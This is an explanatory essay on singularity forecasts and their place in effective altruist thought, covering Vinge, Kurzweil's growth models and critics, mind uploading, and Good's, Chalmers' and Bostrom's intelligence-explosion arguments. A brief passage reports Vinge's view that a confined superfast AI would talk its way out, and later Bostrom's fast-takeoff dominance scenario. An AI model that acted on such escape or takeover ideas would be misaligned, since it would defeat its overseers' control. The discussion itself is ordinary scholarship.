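# Technological singularity forecasts and their role in longtermist and effective altruist thought

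## What the singularity is, and what longtermists and effective altruists believe

A technological singularity is a predicted point beyond which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to foresee or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. It later spread to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Some members took the forecasts seriously enough to move large sums of charitable money in response.

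Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker associated with effective altruism. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. AI is only one of those causes, but in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it describes a team dedicated to working out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Coefficient Giving's other AI teams hedge across earlier and later arrival dates.

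### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite, well-defined value. The idea that history might be heading for something similar predates the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how, in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and how he later predicted that by 2025 at the latest the pace of technology would resemble a straight line to infinity.

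The word "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and computing pioneer, but only through an account by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled that the two had once discussed how technology kept advancing faster, as if humanity were heading for "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, and it doesn't mention thinking machines.

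Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made superhuman intelligence central to the idea of the singularity. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry includes his 2001 recollection that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It also includes a January 1983 piece from the magazine *Omni*, in which he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained that this made it hard to set a believable story more than a century ahead, because he needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

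Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it. Computers might become awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single entity. People might become so closely linked with computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly.

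All of these except the biological route depend largely on improvements in computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady pace of those improvements. He also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, the machines of 1993 were perhaps ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and superhuman machine intelligence would never emerge.

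The essay also makes several arguments that later writers on AI risk took up. Vinge thought bans would fail because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it only lets someone else get there first. He thought confining an AI would fail too, since a mind that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would eventually talk its way out. He had hoped that merging people with computers would be safer than building AI from scratch, but he ended up unsure because enhanced humans would keep the competitive instincts of a species that evolved by fighting. He credited the statistician I. J. Good with the mechanism behind the singularity, machines that design better machines, and thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress.

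### Three meanings that conflict

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of "accelerating change" is that technological advances speed up further advances, so we should expect more change than the recent past suggests. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that can be used to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.

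In Vinge's "event horizon" view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and better brains would make the future different in kind. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, just as you couldn't predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move unless you played as well as it does.

The "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter ones. In the strong version of the idea, each improvement causes, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

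The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who assumes smooth acceleration and extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, a believer in the event horizon must say that no such prediction is possible. A believer in the intelligence explosion must say that the curve is wrong, because designers who think at the speed of transistors will not keep to the pace set by human engineers.

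The strong form of the event horizon claim looks like the weakest of these. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict who will win. The claim is also the least useful to philanthropists, since a donor who believed it literally would have no grounds for preferring one grant to another. People who fund work on AI risk have to think they can foresee at least the broad outline of what follows.

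Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, with the same three as the major groupings. One of the others is close to the opposite of what most people mean by the word, because it places the singularity at the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

Confusion about the singularity persists. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", while Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said humanity was in its foothills. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), experts answered no, saying AI could not yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),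 in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported another expert's view that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, did not prove Altman right.

The Sydney objection relies on a strict reading of the intelligence-explosion meaning. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a looser notion of recursive self-improvement, which includes any case in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, even if humans still do almost all the work. By that definition, recursive self-improvement was already happening, since AI was helping to write the code for new AI systems. But this is still a long way from an explosion, and it may only speed progress up by some fixed amount or fizzle out.

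### Four kinds of growth

How dramatic an explosion would be depends on the kind of growth. The table shows four quantities that each start at 100 and grow by about 10 in the first year.

| Year | Linear: add 10 each year | Exponential: add 10% each year | Superexponential: add 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on | Singular: 1,000 ÷ (10 − year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
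| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 | 200 |
| 9 | 190 | 236 | 3,352 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 6,704 | no finite value |
| 20 | 300 | 673 | about 73 million | formula no longer applies |

Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate forever. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising without limit, so the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. Singular growth is an extreme kind of superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which is year 10 in the table. In year 9, the superexponential quantity is more than three times the singular one, even though it will never become infinite. Ord uses the same sequence of 10%, 20% and 30% to warn that rising growth rates are not in themselves a sign of singular growth.

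This is usually written as dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is some measure of capability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly the present level of A feeds its own growth. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and singular when r is above 1. This formula is too restrictive to produce the table's superexponential column. Under the more general rule dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards, and growth is singular when that integral is finite. The table's last column follows f(A) = A²/1,000, so A reaches infinity in exactly 10 years from a start of 100. If f(A) is A·log(A) instead, the integral is infinite, and A grows faster than any exponential without ever reaching a singularity.

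Sandberg lists infinite progress as one of his nine meanings of "singularity", but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He regrets that the word has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He defends singular models, in which a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, because they can fit well for a time and then break down. In that case, something else must take over before the date the model gives for the singularity.

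In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) notes that many advocates argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. He adds that the shape of the curve depends on the scale, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, Ord explains that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially therefore means little without a stated measure.

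### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruists compare whole causes as well as individual charities, commonly using three tests. Importance is how much good would come of solving a problem, neglectedness is how little money and work it already gets, and tractability is how far extra effort would help. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does, which is the good from solving 1% of the problem, times the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve, times the percentage by which the dollar increases resources. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million, but by 0.01% in a field that has $10 billion, so small and unfashionable causes can rank higher. A singularity scores high on importance if the forecast of it is believable. Tractability is harder to show, and Vinge thought neither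 bans nor confinement would work.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that future people matter morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that what people do now can change how those lives go. Longtermism is a claim about values and doesn't include a forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive. A longtermist may expect it in 2030 or in 2300, or may work on pandemics and hardly think about AI at all.

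An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would count even if nobody died in setting it up, while a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. In 1993, Vinge considered both kinds of outcome without using the term. He named physical extinction as one possibility but thought it might not be the scariest, since human-level minds might survive as specialised components of larger ones.

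Many effective altruists are not longtermists. In the movement's first survey, in 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause, and in the *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* animal welfare was among the highest-rated causes for the first time. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, at least half of the 2024 respondents thought each listed cause should get significant resources or more. Funding is also split among causes. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective giving opportunities, announced that Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for its recommendations in 2026.

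People disagree about whether the most committed members lean further towards longtermism. One reader of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* argued that they do, and that only the less engaged prefer nearer-term causes. The survey's organisers disagreed, because they had sampled people who spend more than five hours a week on a cause and still found them lukewarm about longtermism. Rankings of causes are also an imperfect guide to people's philosophy, because someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can make it a top priority for the sake of people already alive.

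Many longtermists reject the word "singularity". According to AISafety.info, an introductory guide to AI risk, people have used the term inconsistently, and the AI alignment community, which overlaps heavily with longtermism, no longer uses it much. Ord, himself a longtermist, says the word has an "almost mystical undertone" and uses it only in the mathematical sense. Writers in this circle tend to use "intelligence explosion" or "takeoff", which means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Fisher and Severini attribute the move away from "singularity" partly to embarrassment at Kurzweil, who wrote of it as humanity's destiny. They doubt that the people who stopped using the word also gave up the assumptions behind it.

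## Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 and a merger with machines by 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Ray Kurzweil expects AI to match people at every task by 2029, and people to make themselves a billion times more intelligent by 2045 by merging with their machines. He calls the second change the Singularity. He laid out the forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), developed it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

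Kurzweil began forecasting as an inventor in the 1970s, when he decided that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong. He modeled how fast computers, memory and communications were improving so that he could design for the technology that would exist when a product went on sale.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the pace of change is rising, though most people expect it to stay as it was in the recent past. He attributes the acceleration to two feedback loops. In the first, each stage of an evolutionary process produces tools that speed up the next stage, as computer-aided design speeds up the design of new computers. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, which further speeds up its development. He applies this law to biological evolution as well as to technology, which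 he regards as a continuation of evolution by other means.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade. At that pace of doubling, the twenty-first century would contain about 15,000 years of progress at the year 2000 rate. Kurzweil puts the figure at 20,000 because he thinks the acceleration is itself speeding up.

The evidence for such a broad law is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps get steadily shorter. There is much firmer evidence for computers. Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale, because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000.

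This trend spans a series of technologies, each following an S-curve in which growth starts slowly, rises steeply, then flattens as the technology nears its limits. Kurzweil counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, taking over. Fisher and Severini identify this as his main departure from Vinge, who also started from Moore's law but did not distinguish the path of one technology from that of the whole series. The distinction let Kurzweil answer the objection that chips would stop shrinking.

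In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, he derives the trend from two assumptions. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V. Together they give dW/dt = cW, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well, so that

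dW/dt = c·e^(bt)·W, which gives W = W₀·exp[(c/b)(e^(bt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It grows faster than an exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil doubts that growth will ever reach a mathematical singularity, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that "singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but seeing in from outside is difficult.

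The model's weak point is its assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. If each advance in chip design takes more computing than the last, so that knowledge W enters the growth equation as Wᵖ with p below 1, the same exponential rise in spending produces only ordinary exponential growth in the long run. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects, but his evidence for it is mostly that the resulting curve fits twentieth-century data.

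### Where the lines cross

The other line on the graph is the computing power of a human brain. In 2001, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 2005 appendix he used 10¹⁶, which he thought was enough to reproduce what each brain region does. He estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

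His fitted formula for S, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

In 2000 this comes to 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. It reaches 10¹⁶ when the left side equals 16, which requires 3.4 raised to some power to equal 4.5. That power is about 1.23, so the date is 1.23 centuries after 1900, in 2023. Kurzweil gives the same year, though in the main text of the essay and the book he puts brain-level personal computers around 2020. In 1999 he had said 2019.

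The brain estimate seems to be the least certain number here, but an error in it changes the forecast date surprisingly little. Kurzweil notes that a factor of 100 shifts the date by about six years on his curve. If growth didn't accelerate and price-performance doubled every 16 months, a hundredfold error would equal 6.6 doublings, or about nine years. The table gives the crossing date with and without accelerating growth, starting from the same level in 2000.

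| Calculations per second needed | Kurzweil's double exponential | Steady doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (one brain, low estimate) | 2017 | 2020 |
| 10¹⁶ (one brain, his 2005 estimate) | 2023 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁸ (one brain, a hundred times higher) | 2029 | 2038 |
| 10¹⁹ (one brain, simulated in detail) | 2032 | 2043 |
| 10²⁶ (ten billion brains) | 2049 | 2074 |

Replacing double exponential growth with a steady growth rate delays the forecast for one brain by six years and the forecast for all of humanity by 25 years. Kurzweil's claims about the 2040s therefore depend heavily on the growth rate continuing to rise.

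So far, computing power per dollar hasn't risen as fast as Kurzweil expected. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card launched in October 2022 at $1,599, or somewhat under $1,000 in 2000 dollars. It performs about 83 trillion operations per second at ordinary precision and about 660 trillion at the low precision that many AI programs can use. That is between 15 and 120 times short of 10¹⁶, a delay of five to nine years at one doubling every 16 months. But *Trends in GPU price-performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the performance per dollar of graphics chips had been doubling only about every two and a half years. At that rate, a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would delay the forecast by over sixteen years, so the forecast can tolerate such an error only if computing keeps getting cheaper quickly.

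### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil's 2029 date depends on software as well as hardware. In his 2005 book, he expected the hardware for a human-level mind to fit in a personal computer by about 2020. He also expected brain scanning, whose resolution he said was doubling every year, to give researchers working software models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's. The software step has no trend curve comparable to the one for hardware. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* mentions that he has a $20,000 bet on 2029 with Mitchell Kapor, a computing pioneer, and that neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do what he described.

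Kurzweil chose 2045 as a threshold on the hardware curve. He reckoned that by then, the computing power added in a single year would be a billion times that of all human brains. In the appendix, he calculates that $1,000 will buy computing power equal to that of the whole human race in 2049. A trillion dollars, roughly what the world was already spending on computing each year, would then buy a billion times as much. His formula gives about 24 million times for 2045, so he rounded in his own favour by about four years. This makes little difference, since a billion has no special significance in the mathematics. The LessWrong *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* complains that his Singularity is vaguer than the earlier idea of the arrival of machine superintelligence, and it is hard to see what observation in 2045 would settle whether he was right.

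### Modis and the milestones

Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, to show that the acceleration in his chart did not depend on his own choice of events. He also relied on Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had sorted such lists into 28 "canonical" milestones and who later became one of his harshest critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis admitted that only twelve of his lists were independent. One had no dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also worried that people remember recent events better than remote ones, which by itself would make milestones appear more frequent towards the present.

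Kurzweil's use of many lists does not resolve that last worry, because everyone who compiles a list lives at the recent end of it. The chart's design also guarantees some downward slope towards the present, because it compares how long ago each event happened with the time until the next one, and the second number can never be larger than the first. An event a thousand years ago, for example, can't be followed by a gap of a million years.

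Modis tested the trend by extending it. An exponential fitted to his 28 milestones predicted the next one in 2009 and another in 2015. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and infinite change would follow within a year. An S-curve fitted slightly better and predicted the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, wrote that the exponential had predicted five new milestones by then and that none had appeared. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the Internet. That is fourteen years later than the exponential predicted and ten years earlier than the S-curve did. He has since refitted his curve, partly with 25 milestones that he got from ChatGPT and edited, and now expects the next one around 2050.

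Modis also argues more generally that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. An S-curve looks like an exponential until it has covered roughly an eighth of the distance to its ceiling, and he calculates that a technology that has begun to affect society seriously has at most about a fourteenfold increase left. Kurzweil agrees about individual technologies but thinks a new S-curve always takes over, and that the limits of matter and energy are too far off to matter this century. Modis replies that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also flattens.

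Modis must be right that growth stops eventually, but his argument is only useful if someone can say where the ceiling is, and his own estimates have been much too low. In 2012 he expected transistors per chip to increase less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's newest large processor that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, about 26 times as many. He also thought that Internet use in the United States had already peaked at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%. An early S-curve and an exponential fit the same data about equally well, so neither side can determine the ceiling from past growth.

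### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also founded a brain research institute, and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the software half of Kurzweil's forecast in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get it, researchers must either understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argued that understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, but they saw the opposite happening, which they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

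In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer such objections. He mainly argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring. The human genome compresses to around 50 million bytes, only part of which concerns the brain, so the trillions of connections must come from simple patterns repeated many times and then shaped by learning. In the book, he had also described "scientist's pessimism". In 1990, biochemists who had spent the past year on one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that they could finish the rest in fifteen years, but the project finished on time.

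Kurzweil's genome example can be used against him, because sequencing became vastly cheaper without our understanding of genes improving at anything like that rate. The neuroscientist David Linden accused him of mistaking the collection of biological data for biological insight. The compression argument also has a gap, because a short program can take a very long time to understand, and the genome builds a brain only with the help of a developing body.

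Neither side gave enough weight to a third route, building AI without first understanding or copying the brain. Engineers built the language models of the 2020s by training large neural networks on text, without first working out how the brain handles language. One LessWrong commenter, in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, thought Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and that criticism has held up. The complexity brake is therefore not an obstacle to AI, though it may still apply to neuroscience. Kurzweil's preferred route, copying the brain region by region, did not produce the software. But his 2001 essay also proposed training neural networks and then having computers read all the world's literature, which is remarkably close to how language models were built.

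His hardware measure is still a poor proxy for intelligence, and Kurzweil himself calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient". A computer as powerful as a brain is useless without the right program. His estimate also covers only the computation needed to run a mind, and training a neural network takes far more than running it for a second. The price of $1,000 is arbitrary too, because a laboratory that expects to build a human-level AI will spend millions on the machine. Cheap computing has helped researchers train larger networks and try more ideas, but this link between hardware and intelligence is much looser than two crossing lines on a graph suggest.

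### Merging with machines

Kurzweil thinks people will merge with AI because biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, while machine intelligence at least doubles in power every year. He expects that once part of a person's thinking runs on machines, that part will soon do most of the thinking. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes billions of nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller, that would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with neurons. They would first supply virtual reality from inside the nervous system and then extend people's thinking.

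In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects nanobots in the 2030s to link the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. A person could then use extra layers of artificial neocortex, much as a phone uses a data centre. He expects uploading, or copying a mind onto a computer, around 2040. In 2005 he estimated that it would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times what he allowed for a human-level machine, and 10¹⁸ bits of memory. He expects most people to reach this point gradually, as the artificial portion of their minds grows, and the process to have transformed humanity by 2045. His figure for the gain in intelligence has varied, from a billionfold in some statements to a millionfold in a 2024 interview.

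Brain-computer interfaces in 2026 are medical devices, chiefly for people with paralysis. They have improved at reading signals from the brain. In 2006 the best systems managed about five letters a minute, and enthusiasts who extended the trend expected communication at the speed of speech by 2020. Willett and colleagues, in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), reached 62 words a minute with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, a bit under half the speed of normal conversation. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant into a human patient in January 2024 and reported 21 trial participants two years later. Its device has 1,024 electrodes, while the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. These implants let people move a cursor or produce words they had already thought of. None gives its user better reasoning or a larger memory, and nobody has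 put a working nanobot into a human brain. Kurzweil had a century of data behind his curve for computing, but he has no comparable series for brain-computer interfaces.

Whole brain emulation is further off still. It requires copying a brain's structure in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as the strength of each connection and how it changes with experience. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't use it to reproduce all of the worm's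 behaviour.

### Would the merged person be you?

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that even if the technology worked, someone who merged with AI might not survive the process. She criticizes patternism, the theory that a person is a pattern of information and survives as long as that pattern does. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" in the 2005 book and points out that the particles in his brain and body change within weeks while their pattern continues. On this view, if he survives the replacement of all his atoms, he can also survive the replacement of his neurons by electronics that do the same job.

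Schneider's first objection is that a pattern can be copied. If a machine scans your brain and runs the pattern on a computer while you are still alive, there are two beings with your pattern. They can't both be you, since they are in different places having different experiences. If the upload isn't you while you are alive, your death a minute later can hardly turn it into you, so having the same pattern isn't enough to make it you. The second objection concerns enhancement and bears more directly on the merger. Merging is meant to change the pattern, by a factor of a million or more if Kurzweil is right, so a patternist has to say which changes a person can survive. A person clearly survives ordinary learning and seems not to survive the replacement of nearly all their memories and ways of thinking, but the theory doesn't determine where the line falls.

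Kurzweil had seen the first problem, and he agrees that he would object if someone copied him in his sleep and then told him that his old body was no longer needed. He answers that if surgeons replaced one small part of your brain at a time, and you felt and behaved the same after each step, there would be no moment at which you stopped existing. Patternists can also require continuity, so that a person is a changing pattern in which each stage grows out of the last. Under this definition, the copy on the computer is not the original person, but someone who merges slowly with machines remains the same person.

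Gradual replacement is a decent answer to the copying objection. It answers the other objection less well, because a long chain of small changes can end in someone with nothing in common with the person at the start, and people disagree about whether that counts as survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this may not matter much, since we should care instead about psychological connection with future people, which comes in degrees. On that view, an early, modest merger keeps most of what matters, and the billionfold one keeps very little. Schneider also points out that we don't know whether the electronics would be conscious. If they aren't, the person's experience would gradually disappear while the behaviour continued. She advises humility about the metaphysics and caution about merging.

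### What effective altruists kept

Effective altruists who work on AI kept Kurzweil's interest in the cost of computation, and some of them repeated his comparison with the brain more carefully. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, given the right software. He considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ a plausible range, which includes Kurzweil's figure. Carlsmith stated that he was not forecasting when anyone would write the software.

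Longtermists and effective altruists dropped Kurzweil's claim that the singularity was inevitable. Fisher and Severini contrast Kurzweil, who argued that the law of accelerating returns made it certain, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that it depended on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being possible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but not guaranteed. A conditional forecast is more useful to people comparing grants, because they can multiply its probability by the value at stake.

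The merger never became a main funding priority. Coefficient Giving has funds for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and global health, among others, but none for brain interfaces or uploading. Yudkowsky, one of the most influential writers on AI risk, had explained why before the large grants began. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he expected AI to come before any powerful enhancement of the human brain. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747 instead of building the aeroplane from scratch.

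Bostrom considered the alternatives in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought brain implants carried surgical risks for benefits that a healthy person could mostly get from a screen and keyboard. The eye already takes in nearly ten million bits per second, so the bottleneck is making sense of the information, which a faster connection wouldn't help with. Genetic enhancement would be slow because the children would have to grow up first. He expected no whole brain emulation within about fifteen years because too many of the necessary tools did not yet exist, whereas an AI breakthrough might come with little warning. Work on emulation could even backfire, since partial knowledge of the brain might help someone build a brain-inspired AI that nobody knew how to control.

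Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the nanobots needed to merge with it in the 2030s, which leaves some years when the AI exists but people have not merged with it. He isn't very worried about those years, because he expects machines that grow out of our civilisation to share its values. *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) faults his 2024 book for neglecting the ethical and existential dilemmas that such changes would bring. For effective altruists who fund AI safety, those years are most of the problem, and any help from enhanced humans would come too late unless someone slowed AI down first. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest roughly this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they call for a halt to the development of superintelligence and see making humans smarter as one of the better uses of the time.

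## The intelligence explosion argument and the conditions it needs

Kurzweil got his dates by extending curves. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a curve, because it starts from what a sufficiently capable machine could do. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published it in 1965. In the passage that Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it goes roughly like this:

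1. An "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The weak point is the move from 3 to 4. Good assumed that each better machine would design a better one still, but in this passage he doesn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. The machines would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,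 reject Good's "unquestionably" for this kind of reason. Even if AI could do all AI research, diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent an explosion.

### Chalmers and the size of each improvement

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer would then be at least 10% better at design, and its successor would gain at least another 10%. At 10% per generation, intelligence would grow about elevenfold in 25 generations and a thousandfold in about 73. Chalmers had in mind machines that exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

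His evidence for the thesis was thin. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that it rested mainly on the example of Turing, whose design abilities differed relatively little from an average person's, yet who could design a computer when the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, but the thesis has to hold over many generations of machines. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. Both objections seem right, so Turing's example can't establish the thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

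### Bostrom's optimization power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom allowed for improvements getting harder. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence I and recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I² and I goes to infinity in a finite time.

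In his worked example of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant human effort had been doubling the capability of AI (I) every 18 months, about the pace of Moore's law combined with better software. If constant effort produces ever larger absolute gains in this way, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. If the AI then adds its own effort, which starts out equal to the human effort and grows in proportion to I, the equation becomes dI/dt = k(1 + I)I, where the 18-month doubling fixes k. Capability doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level shortly before month 18, and reaches infinity at month 18.

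Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasted months or years, and he thought it highly likely that a takeoff would be one or the other. The speed mattered because a project with a small lead could become dominant before its rivals had time to respond.

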